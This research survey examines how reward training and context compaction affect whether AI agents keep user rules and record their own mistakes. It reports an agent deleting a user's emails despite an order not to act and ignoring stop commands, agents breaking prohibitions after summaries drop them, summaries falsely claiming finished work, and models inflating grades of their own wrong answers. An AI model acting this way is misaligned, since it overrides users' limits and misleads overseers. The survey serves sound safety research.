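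On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, a judging model accepted 62.7% of answers from the reward-trained Memory-R1. It accepted 45.7% from Mem0, a system that prompts a model to manage its memory, and 58.8% from a version of Memory-R1 trained to imitate GPT-5. Memory-R1's scores reflect training of both the memory manager and the answer agent. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* that such gains can come from better reading of the memory store while the store itself remains incomplete. However, Yan and colleagues found that training the manager alone helped.

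The training set had only 152 questions, and it left out the benchmark's adversarial questions because they had no reference answers. Storing or deleting a fact that affects none of the answers does not change the reward.

Since the answer agent only answers questions, few of a user's rules could hinder it, but a request for confidentiality could. Suppose a user asked the assistant never to repeat his address, and a training question then asked for it. An answer agent that obeyed the request would score 0, so the manager would get a higher reward by deleting the request. Yan and colleagues do not report such a case.

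In one experiment, changing the reward changed what a model wrote, although the experiment tested answers instead of memory records. An answer agent was trained once on exact match with reference answers and once on the verdict of a judging model. Asked whether John and James had studied together, the first version answered "Yes" and the second wrote a full sentence of explanation. The second version's answers passed the judge more often (63.6% against 57.5%), but their wording matched the reference answers less closely.

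### One score for every memory write

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions about documents much longer than its context window. The model reads up to 5,000 tokens at a time and, after each piece, overwrites its memory with a new one of about 1,000 tokens. After the last piece, it answers using only the question and the memory. The reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

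The algorithm runs a group of G attempts at the same question and calculates an advantage for each, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

It applies this single number to every token of every memory written during the attempt. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.375, so every memory in a successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.625 and every memory in a failed one gets −0.375.

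Fei and colleagues argue that a single final score is a poor way to credit memory writes, because it rewards irrelevant writes that happen to precede success and penalises good writes that share an attempt with a bad one. When every attempt in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the algorithm learns nothing about the task. Their system instead credits each stretch of writing for the facts that a reader can later recover from it. Over enough attempts, the errors from a single score should largely cancel out, so they are more likely to slow learning than to consistently teach the agent to lose rules.

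MemAgent is given the question before it reads, so it can discard whatever the answer doesn't need. *Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a version that wrote its memory without seeing the question. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, MemAgent scored 51.6 and the other version scored 11.7. Much of MemAgent's success therefore seems to depend on having the question when it writes its memory.

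### Rewards for a memory with several uses

Zhang and colleagues built their Unified Memory Agent to write its memory before it sees any question. It processes a long text in chunks, with one session of memory operations for each chunk. During training, the model builds 16 alternative memories of the same text and uses each of them to answer the same M questions. For memory i, the reward for writing session k is

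R_mem(i, k) = λ · r_tool(i, k) + (1/M) Σⱼ r_outcome(i, j)

Here r_outcome(i, j) is the score for the answer to question j, and r_tool(i, k) measures whether the session's memory operations were valid, for instance by the share of correctly formatted calls. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

With ten questions, this reward falls by 0.1 if losing a fact makes one right answer wrong. Making one invalid call out of five also lowers it by 0.1. Losing a user's rule does not lower the reward unless it affects an answer or the validity of a call.

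Asking several questions gives the model that writes the memory an incentive to keep a wider range of facts than MemAgent needs. The same model also answers from the memory and can search the original text, so some omissions do no harm. The agent averaged 75.9 across 13 benchmarks with reinforcement learning and 59.7 without it.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, use a broader reward for AgeMem, an agent that manages both its long-term store and its current context through tool calls. For a whole attempt τ, the reward is

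R(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(τ) + P(τ)

The terms Rᵢ, weighted by wᵢ, cover task performance and memory quality. P penalizes redundant storage, excessive tool use and uncontrolled context growth. AgeMem's reward therefore measures more than the task outcome. A term for memory quality could protect a user's rule if it rewarded keeping rules, but a storage penalty discourages keeping any line that adds nothing to the other terms, as the cost k does in the worked example.

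AgeMem's training could teach the agent to discard rules for another reason. The agent first has a casual conversation and may store what it learns. The software then clears its context and shows it distracting messages unrelated to the coming question. Finally, the agent answers the question, and the algorithm applies the resulting advantage to every earlier step. A user's standing rule may look much like one of these distractions, because it often doesn't affect the final answer either.

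A reward that scores each memory separately may still measure only task performance. *MemPO* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) adds a score for each memory to the reward for a correct final answer. This score is higher when the memory raises the probability of the correct answer above its probability given the earlier history. A faithful record of a user's rule would raise the score only if the rule helped the model predict that answer.

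### Rewards based on coding tasks

Coding agents are closer to the agents in the worked example, because they take many actions and may have to follow rules about how they do so. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents that summarise their history when the context is nearly full. The same model writes the summary and then continues from it, normally with the last two turns kept word for word. The reward depends only on whether the finished task is correct. Li and colleagues decided against a separate reward for summary quality because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details help the agent continue.

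Compaction divides an attempt into segments. If the algorithm simply placed the final reward at the end of each segment, an early summary would get credit as if success had followed immediately. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the advantage in each segment by

(γλ)^N

where N is the number of tokens the model generates in later segments. Here γ and λ are discount settings, and this λ is unrelated to the one in the Unified Memory Agent's reward. If γλ were 0.9999, a summary segment followed by 10,000 tokens of later work would keep about 37% of its advantage. In MemAgent, by contrast, an early memory gets the same advantage as the last one. Discounting weakens the influence of reward on early summaries whether it favours keeping a detail or losing it.

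Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, trained a coding agent to decide for itself when to compact. They first ran the base model on coding tasks while GPT-5.5-Codex reviewed its work and replaced poorly timed compactions, faulty summaries and misguided next steps before they took effect. They fine-tuned the agent on 1,052 of these corrected attempts, then trained it by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the only reward signal was whether the final code passed the task's tests, and it applied equally to the code, the summaries and the decisions to compact. However, the model had already learned from corrected summaries during fine-tuning.

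| System | Who writes | Who reads | What the reward scores | Does following side constraints or admitting errors affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1, Yan and colleagues | Memory manager | Frozen answer agent | Exact match with a reference answer | No |
| MemAgent, Yu and colleagues | Trained model | Same model | Correct final answer | No |
| Unified Memory Agent, Zhang and colleagues | Trained model | Same model, which can also search the original text | Average score over several answers, plus valid tool calls | No separate term |
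| AgeMem, Yu and colleagues | Trained model | Same model | Task performance and memory quality, with penalties for redundant storage, tool use and context growth | No separate term in the overall formula |
| AutoCompact, Zhang and colleagues | Trained model | Same model | Whether the final code passes the tests | Only if the tests check for it; not reported |
| CompactionRL, Li and colleagues | Trained model | Same model | Whether the finished task is correct | Only if the grading checks for it; not reported |

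### Training behind deployed models

Some developers already use outcome rewards to train summarization in models they release. Li and colleagues report that CompactionRL is part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Cursor says it trains Composer to summarize in the same basic way.

OpenAI gives less detail about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it describes as "natively trained" to work across compactions. This indicates that training included compaction, but not what the reward measured or whether it applied to the compacted text. Zhang and colleagues note in their work on AutoCompact that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code compact the context automatically when it is nearly full. This is a feature of the software around the model, and it could work the same way whether or not the model's summaries were trained on reward.

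### What training changed

Li and colleagues first tested how much summaries matter by having different models write them while the same model wrote the code. The success rate on a sample of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, so better summaries could earn more reward.

They then trained two versions of their agent with compaction. The training objective included the model's summary tokens along with the rest of its output in the first version, and excluded them in the second. Summaries grew longer and more detailed in the first version and became shorter in the second. With the larger of the two models they trained, including the summary tokens also raised success from 64.5% to 66.4% on the SWE-bench sample and from 21.7% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

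The two versions had the same reward and differed in whether it acted directly on the summaries, so the comparison is evidence that training summaries on reward made them longer in this setting. Summaries became shorter in the other version, but the algorithm was not reinforcing short summaries, so the change was probably a side effect of training the same weights on other output. Training on reward can therefore shorten a record even if a shorter record doesn't earn more reward. Length is only a rough guide to content, since a long summary can still omit the one rule that matters.

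In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested the content of the summaries more directly by having Claude Opus 5 score summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared CompactionRL with a model trained on the same kind of reward without compaction.

| What the judge scored | Trained without compaction | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements and constraints | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state of the work | 3.28 | 3.53 |
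| Failures and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Validity of next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Usefulness for continuing | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Overall | 3.30 | 3.52 |

The overall difference was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.42), a modest improvement that rests on one judging model. It can't be credited to the reward on summary tokens alone, because the comparison model had never trained with compaction. Li and colleagues do not report these scores for the version that left summary tokens out of the objective. Still, the results give no sign that outcome reward taught the model to hide its failures, which it recorded slightly better than the comparison model did. The prompt may have helped, since it repeats the original task and calls for all user messages and any errors.

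Some of the weaker summaries gave the wrong reason for a failed test, and others presented a temporary debugging choice as the final solution. Some claimed the work was finished because tests had passed, even though the code still violated an explicit requirement. Outcome reward would discourage this last fault only if the final grading caught the violation. Otherwise the attempt would earn full reward, and the algorithm would reinforce the false claim.

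AutoCompact's summaries also improved without a reward for compaction. Between fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, the share of summaries that omitted relevant task or workspace state fell from 3.1% to 0.2%, and the share without a concrete next action fell from 8.2% to 2.2%. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 32.2% to 39.6%. Zhang and colleagues detected omissions by keyword, with some manual checks, so a summary could pass by mentioning a topic without describing it accurately. The agent also compacted on 58.5% of tasks after reinforcement learning, up from 44.3%, so the two sets of summaries cover different histories.

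One example suggests how the reward helped. After fine-tuning alone, the agent wrote in its summary that a syntax error was unresolved but proposed finishing without further work, and the code failed. After reinforcement learning, the agent wrote in its summary for the same task that the edits were complete and proposed checking them, and the code passed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent trained to imitate good summaries may still choose a next step that does not follow from the state it recorded, whereas the outcome reward depends on what the agent does next.

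Their results do show a benefit from forgetting. When they made the trained agent keep its full history even when it decided to compact it, its success rate fell by 19.9 percentage points with a budget of $0.10 per task and by 1.9 points with a budget of $4.00. Long outputs and abandoned ideas cost money to process and can distract the agent, so an outcome reward encourages it to discard them.

### Why these results leave binding constraints open

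The agents in CompactionRL and AutoCompact learned to preserve information that helped them finish their tasks. CompactionRL's summaries did not become less detailed and AutoCompact's did not omit more, which suggests that outcome rewards do not generally teach agents to keep poor records. Omitting a file path or error message can make later work fail, so training makes such omissions less likely, and in these cases the reward coincides with the user's interests.

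Keeping a binding constraint in memory lowers the reward instead of raising it. An algorithm that learns to keep a file path because doing so leads to success would, for the same reason, learn to drop the rule in the worked example. This argument requires that outcome reward can shape summaries through their effect on the task, and the two coding experiments show that it can. Neither reports a test in which keeping a rule made success less likely.

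The reward gives an agent a reason to keep requirements that the tests check. The judge's score for "task requirements and constraints" doesn't show whether the agent also keeps constraints that the tests don't check or that make the tests harder to pass, because Li and colleagues do not report a separate score for those.

Unless modified, both designs also limit what such a test could show. AutoCompact keeps the original task unchanged when it compacts, so only rules the user added later would depend on the summary. CompactionRL prompts the agent to resume work "without asking any further questions." This conflicts with a user's rule to ask before changing shared files, so the agent might not ask even if its summary preserved the rule.

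AutoCompact's low rate of omissions before reinforcement learning may also matter. Training can reinforce only omissions that occur, so if AutoCompact dropped binding constraints as rarely as it dropped other task information, it would be slow to learn to drop them. An agent without AutoCompact's preparation before reinforcement learning would probably learn to drop them sooner.

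## Do rules and prohibitions disappear from agents' memory?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, began deleting her emails. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes screenshots in which she types "Do not do that" and, two minutes later, "STOP OPENCLAW" while the agent keeps issuing deletion commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on.

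Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

This explanation depends on Yue's own account. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* notes that the outlet could not independently verify what happened, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes both the event and its cause to Yue. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to someone who suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She said she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed one. A lost instruction also would not explain why the agent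 failed to obey the orders to stop that Yue sent while it was already deleting.

Three studies from 2026 measured how often compaction loses rules like hers. All three tested existing models and none trained a write policy, so they can show that rules go missing and what agents do afterwards, but not that training on reward taught any model to drop them.

### Repeating the incident a hundred times

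Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox test on Yue's report. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had a mailbox of 460 emails. These were too many to fit below 100,000 tokens, the limit at which the software compacted the history. The software didn't require approval for deletions, so the user's instruction was the only safeguard. In each of 20 runs, the researchers let the agent work until compaction, then continued from that point five times, each time with a different neutral phrase such as "Continue."

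The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. The summary still contained the rule in 25 of the 100, so 5 of the 20 summaries had kept it. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 continuations with the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 without it (37%). Losing the rule made a violation much more likely, but in most continuations without it the agent still deleted nothing.

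Wang and colleagues found that three-quarters of the summaries left out the user's one explicit prohibition. The summarisation prompt doesn't explain the loss. They used OpenClaw's prompt, which comes from a program called Pi and includes a heading for constraints and preferences, with an instruction to list any that the user mentioned.

The experiment covers one model and one rule, and its 100 continuations share 20 histories, so the 30% is a poor estimate of the risk to an ordinary user. It also has no comparison group that kept the full history, so some deletions might have happened because the agent had reached a later stage of the job. However, repeating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which suggests that many deletions happened because the rule was missing.

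### How often a summary keeps a rule

For a larger test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints of five kinds. These governed what the agent could do (draft emails but never send them), what information it could reveal, how it worked (search the web before answering), which of several equally good answers it chose (metric units over imperial ones) and how it formatted its replies (bullet points only). Wang and colleagues added one constraint at a time to the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, compacted the history, and asked GPT-5.4 whether the result still contained the constraint as an instruction. A human who judged 50 of the cases without seeing GPT-5.4's answers agreed with it on all of them.

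In a simple average across eight compaction methods and three kinds of history, 17% of the rules survived. The individual figures range from 0% to 98%.

| Method of compaction | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
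| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The first two methods don't use a language model to write a summary, and they lose an early rule almost automatically. Summaries by the three open models kept about 9% of rules on average, while those by GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The 17% therefore depends heavily on which methods Wang and colleagues included.

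Summaries of longer histories lost more rules. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% with histories of 10,000 tokens. The summaries barely grew with the history. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens about a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 about a history of 100,000, so it compressed the longer history by a factor of about 160, compared with 19 for the shorter one.

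The position of the rule also mattered. With the same model and prompt, the summary kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message before compaction. Halving the length of the history raised the figure for the first message to 59% and left the figure for the last message almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues infer that a rule is more likely to survive when it is close to the instruction to summarise, which comes at the end.

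Stronger wording helped a little. In the same setting, the summary kept 24% of rules that the user simply stated. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised this to 38%, adding "For the rest of this session" to 36%, and adding both to 37%. Rules about how to work tended to be kept least often and preferences most often. But none of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared at 100,000 tokens kept more than 36% of any kind of instruction, averaged over the three kinds of history.

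Because these rules had been added artificially to existing histories, Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems. Each came with the history of a coding agent that could see the constraint while working on the problem. The best method kept 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, far more than in the artificial test, because some agents had repeated the constraint as they worked.

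Wang and colleagues tested whether lost rules affect behaviour by giving a model the compacted history and asking it to choose between a response that followed the rule and one that broke it. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant response 46% of the time when it had never seen the rule, 59% with a summary it had written using Anthropic's prompt, and 98% when the rule came directly after the summary. With the full history, including the rule, it complied only 65% of the time, which suggests that a long history can weaken a rule's effect even when the rule's text is intact.

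The result was different for the real constraints. The model chose the compliant response 80% of the time when LLMLingua-2 kept only 0.8% of them, and only slightly more often, 83%, with the method that kept the most. Either other parts of the history pointed to the right choice, or the model would have made it anyway. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations because every history came from an agent that had seen the constraint.

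### What agents do when the rule is gone

*Governance Decay* reports a more direct test of behaviour. An agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and works through a series of harmless steps. It then gets a request that it would normally fulfil with an action the rule forbids, and must respond with a single tool call. A program, rather than a judging model, counts violations by checking that call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an outside address.

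The experiment tested seven models on nine rules under seven conditions, running each combination three times, for 1,323 episodes in all. The main comparison is between two conditions with 189 episodes each. Agents never broke the rule when it was in the full history, but they broke it in 30% of episodes after one compaction. In a third condition, where agents never received the rule, they broke it in 47% of episodes.

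After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of episodes, GPT-5.4-mini in 41%, Qwen3.6-27B in 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and Gemini-3.5-flash in 4%. GLM-5.1 never broke it. DeepSeek broke the rule more often after compaction than when it had never received the rule (37%), and the paper suggests that a summary can make the pending task look normal while omitting the rule against it. But each condition had only 27 episodes, so the gap is six episodes and could be chance.

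For five of the models, a judge also determined whether the rule had survived in the compacted history. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had not. These totals include episodes from the paper's separate experiments on deliberate attacks, but the results were almost the same when three judges re-scored 81 compaction episodes by majority vote. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not.

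This correlation could arise if some tasks produced both poor summaries and careless behaviour. To rule that out, the study tested GLM-5.1 on hand-edited summaries. GLM-5.1 violated the rule in 60% of episodes when the rule was removed from the summary. It never did so when the rule was put back into the same summary, or when it had an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. The absence of the rule therefore caused the violations in this setting.

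Another experiment separated the model that wrote the summary from the model that acted on it. Each cell below shows the share of 15 episodes in which the agent broke a company rule.

| Who wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record evidently depended on its own summaries, since it broke the rule in about half the episodes when it relied on another model's. *Governance Decay* concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. The table supports the claim about the summariser better than the claim about the agent. All three agents did well with GLM's summaries, but with DeepSeek's the violation rate ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek. When a summary omits a rule, the outcome depends on how cautious the agent is without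 it.

That also explains why the kind of rule mattered. Five of the nine rules were company policies that a model would have no reason to follow unless told to, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on non-English emails. The other four were safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of the company policies by 50 percentage points and violations of the safety norms by 6. A model that would refuse to disclose a social security number anyway behaves the same whether or not its summary mentions the rule, so the smaller increase isn't evidence that summaries preserved the safety norms better. Tests that use only well-known prohibitions could therefore miss most of the damage from compaction.

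Shorter summaries omitted the rule more often. When the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. DeepSeek's violation rate rose from 20% to 65%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

The study's main tests deliberately used tight word limits, and each prohibited request arrived soon after compaction. Its 30% figure therefore measures what can happen when an agent needs a rule it has just lost, not how often agents break rules in ordinary use. The result also applies only to rules given in the conversation, in stored memory or in tool results. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software left intact.

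### Rules in long coding jobs

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* studies frontier models on much longer jobs. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, and must write its own version. To prevent cheating, the task prompt says that the agent must not copy the original program's source or binary into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation that neither derives from the original nor merely wraps it. Copying the original would be an easy way to pass the tests, so an agent that could do it undetected would benefit from breaking these rules.

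The software doesn't carry the task prompt over, so the rules last only if the agent's summary repeats them. The summarisation prompt includes an instruction to list constraints that should persist. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged which of the three rules each summary still included.

The first summary was missing an average of 0.92 rules, rising to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that has been dropped can seldom be recovered. Some of the rise may come from a change in the mix of models, though, because the GPT models compacted far more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and so produced more of the late summaries.

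| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number of rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

These averages cover every summary in a run, which makes models that compact often look worse. Compaction frequency can't explain the whole difference, because both GPT models dropped more than one rule on average at their first compaction. The models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show the cause, and it provides no evidence about the effect of any particular training reward.

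The judge's verdicts look reliable. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed closely with them on all three rules. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge marked a rule as present and the researcher marked it as missing, so the true losses may be slightly higher. It is less certain how far the results apply elsewhere, because they come from three programming tasks, one summarisation prompt and one set of rules.

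### Why goals survive better than rules

The same agents usually remembered what they were supposed to build. On two of the study's three benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well when the software compacted their history at 160,000 tokens as when it waited until 380,000. At the lower limit, GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run instead of 2. Results on the third benchmark varied too much to support a conclusion. Earlier compaction affected GPT-5.3-Codex more. It scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest limit, compared with about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens and above.

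*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* attributes this resilience to the agent's files. An agent that forgets which functions it has written can open the code and look. It can't recover a ban on internet access that way, because the ban appeared only in the conversation. The goal also affects every step, so a summary written to help the agent continue will nearly always include it, whereas a side constraint may be irrelevant for hours before it matters.

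Real coding sessions show the same contrast. The researchers took 44 sessions in which a person had worked with a coding agent and the software had compacted the history at least once. A language model extracted 269 constraints that the user had stated and that still applied, and a judge checked whether the next summary conveyed each one. The summaries lost 19% of them overall, but the rate depended on the type:

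- Feature requirements, which specify what to build, had a loss rate of 6.2%.
- Process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, had a loss rate of 35.9%.
- Scope exclusions, which put something off limits ("don't touch X"), had a loss rate of 36.8%.

A second judge from another developer was stricter and counted 24.5% of all constraints as lost. It reversed the order of the two worst categories, but both remained well above the overall rate. These percentages are based on small counts, and the sample had only 39 process instructions.

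The method may also have overstated how well feature requirements survived, because the judge counted a constraint as preserved if the summary clearly implied it. A summary that lists a finished login page implies that the user wanted one, but a summary of completed work rarely implies that the agent should have stopped to ask, so a prohibition usually has to be stated explicitly to survive. The contrast is still real, because the next stretch of work relies on the same summary.

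### Why the loss rates differ

The share of rules lost, converted to a common scale, varies widely between studies. It averaged 83% in Wang and colleagues' artificial test and was 78% in the 81 re-scored episodes from *Governance Decay*, about 31% in the first summaries on ProgramBench, and 19% in the real coding sessions.

Part of the gap arises because the studies defined rules differently. More than a third of the constraints from the real sessions were feature requirements, which Wang and colleagues would mostly treat as part of the goal. The rates for process instructions and scope exclusions, around 36%, are more comparable to those in the other studies.

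The choice of model matters at least as much. On ProgramBench, with the same software and prompt, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 17% of the rules, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 91%. Wang and colleagues tested mostly smaller open models, so their average is weak evidence of what a frontier model would do.

Prompts also have large effects, but not always in the expected direction. Switching from Anthropic's general prompt to Pi's, which has a heading for constraints, raised GPT-5.4-mini's retention from 26% to 98% on research histories but lowered it from 28% to 7% on chats. The software around the model can matter just as much. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction in the main experiment of *Governance Decay*, but it did so in 14 of 20 episodes when LangMem, a widely used summarisation tool, managed its history.

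The way researchers build a long history can make a rule look obsolete. Wang and colleagues assembled each of their chat histories from about 128 separate conversations on related topics. A rule in the first message precedes more than a hundred changes of subject, so a summariser might reasonably treat it as part of a conversation that ended long ago. This may be why the chat setting produced some of the worst results. But at 100,000 tokens, their research histories didn't need to be combined in this way, and the open models still lost at least 80% of the rules. In *Governance Decay*, the histories were much shorter, and the tight word limit caused most of the losses. With 300 words to spare, only 12% of summaries lost the rule.

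The judges also applied different standards. The judge for Wang and colleagues' summaries was told to be strict and look for a stated instruction. The ProgramBench judge had to count a rule as missing unless the summary stated it explicitly. For the real coding sessions, a clear implication was enough. Applying this lenient standard to all three sets of summaries would probably narrow the gap, but nobody has scored them all the same way.

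Estimates of how often a lost rule leads to a violation vary even more. The rate was high in *Governance Decay* (38%) because every agent faced a request that tempted it to break the rule. Agents on ProgramBench had fewer occasions to break one. Among runs that had not broken a rule before their first compaction, agents broke it before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). In both datasets, agents broke dropped rules more often than preserved ones, as expected, but either difference could easily be due to chance. Half of the dropped constraints in the coding sessions never became relevant again, so losing them had no visible consequence for the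 user.

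## Do agents leave their own mistakes out of what they record?

Whether an agent benefits from recording a mistake depends on who reads the record next. If the agent will read it, a reward for task success often favours an honest note. Du's debugging assistant, for example, repeated a failed fix because it had no record of trying it. A final report to a user or grader comes too late to improve the work and can only change the reader's opinion of it. If the agent's reward depends on that opinion, a flattering report will get more reward unless the reader checks it.

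Like the studies of lost rules, the main studies of both kinds of record tested existing models, so they can show whether the errors favour the agent but not why. Shortening a record should, by itself, remove successes about as often as failures. If failures are left out more often, or the record credits the agent with work it didn't do, the errors favour the agent.

### Answers that agents grade themselves

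Some agents learn from experience without any change to the model's weights. They store each task with their answer and a score for how good it was, then look up similar cases later. Outside benchmarks, nobody supplies the right answer, so the model often scores its own work. If it scores a wrong answer as right, the answer is stored with no record that it was wrong.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models endorse their own wrong answers to factual questions. The model answered each question, graded its answer without seeing the correct one, and stored the result. The researchers checked the answers only afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 had endorsed 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers did not establish the correct answers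 in the same way for all three.

The errors make the agent look better, and they don't shorten the text. But a model that doesn't know the right answer may not recognise that its own is wrong. When GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini regraded Haiku's answers, their errors correlated with Haiku's (0.31 and 0.32), although they had no reason to favour Haiku. A checker that looked up outside evidence made errors that were almost unrelated to Haiku's (0.05). This suggests that the models share false beliefs, though Haiku may also have been lenient with itself.

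Asadolahi and colleagues report that agents reused the most overvalued wrong answers more often when the software ranked memories by score, but they don't say how strong the association was. The association is almost guaranteed, because a wrong answer is overvalued by exactly the score it receives and this software picks memories with high scores.

Their second experiment is more informative. An agent wrote database queries to answer 1,534 questions from a benchmark called BIRD, and the model graded those queries itself. It marked 90% of its right queries as correct, but also 76% of its wrong ones. For each question, the software retrieved the four most similar earlier cases, regardless of grade, and showed them to the model with their grades. The agent failed 32% of the time when none of the retrieved cases was a wrong query marked as correct, and 61% of the time when all of them were. The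 failure rate also rose with the number of such cases within each of the benchmark's three levels of difficulty.

Asadolahi and colleagues argue that such errors feed on themselves. If an agent fails at a rate e, endorses a share ℓ of its wrong answers and endorses a share s of its right ones, the share of endorsed memories that are wrong is

eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

With e at 0.32, this comes to 28%. If bad memories then cause more failures, which produce more bad memories, their model settles at 45%, close to the 42% they observed. But the formula may explain the 42% without this feedback. The same agent failed on 47.6% of the questions when it had no memory, and putting that rate into the formula gives 43%. The questions for which the agent retrieved clean memories may just have been easier in ways the three difficulty levels don't capture.

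An experiment that changed only the grades gives better evidence that inflated grades do harm. A program lowered the grade of stored queries that had visibly failed, for example by crashing or returning nothing. The agent then answered 56.9% of questions correctly, compared with 54.0% when it relied on its own grades and 52.4% without a memory. An outcome reward covering the whole series of questions would therefore encourage the agent to grade more honestly, but a reward for the current question alone would not, because the grade only affects later questions. If a developer used the agent's own grades as the reward, the agent would gain by inflating them.

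### Lessons drawn from bad luck

Agents can also record mistakes they did not make. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models 256 invented tasks, each with a choice of two tools. The better tool had worked in 80–93% of earlier runs and the worse one in 50–70%. The model wrote a lesson from a scripted run in which an agent used one of the tools and succeeded or failed as the experimenter had decided. A new session of the same model then chose a tool after seeing both tools' track records, the result of the last run and one memory item.

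After the better tool had failed by chance, new sessions that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions given an irrelevant memory item. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of runs with the lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

Some of these choices may have been reasonable. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points in the half of the tasks where a recent failure could reasonably have suggested that the tool was still broken. It was about 4 points in the other half, where the track record included a statement that failures were independent one-off events.

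These lessons worked against the agent by treating a sound decision as a fault. If agents tended to flatter their past conduct, this should have shown up after the worse tool succeeded by luck. In that case, sessions with the lesson chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for sessions with an irrelevant item. But such a tendency would have been hard to detect in this test, because the worse tool's poor record was visible in every session.

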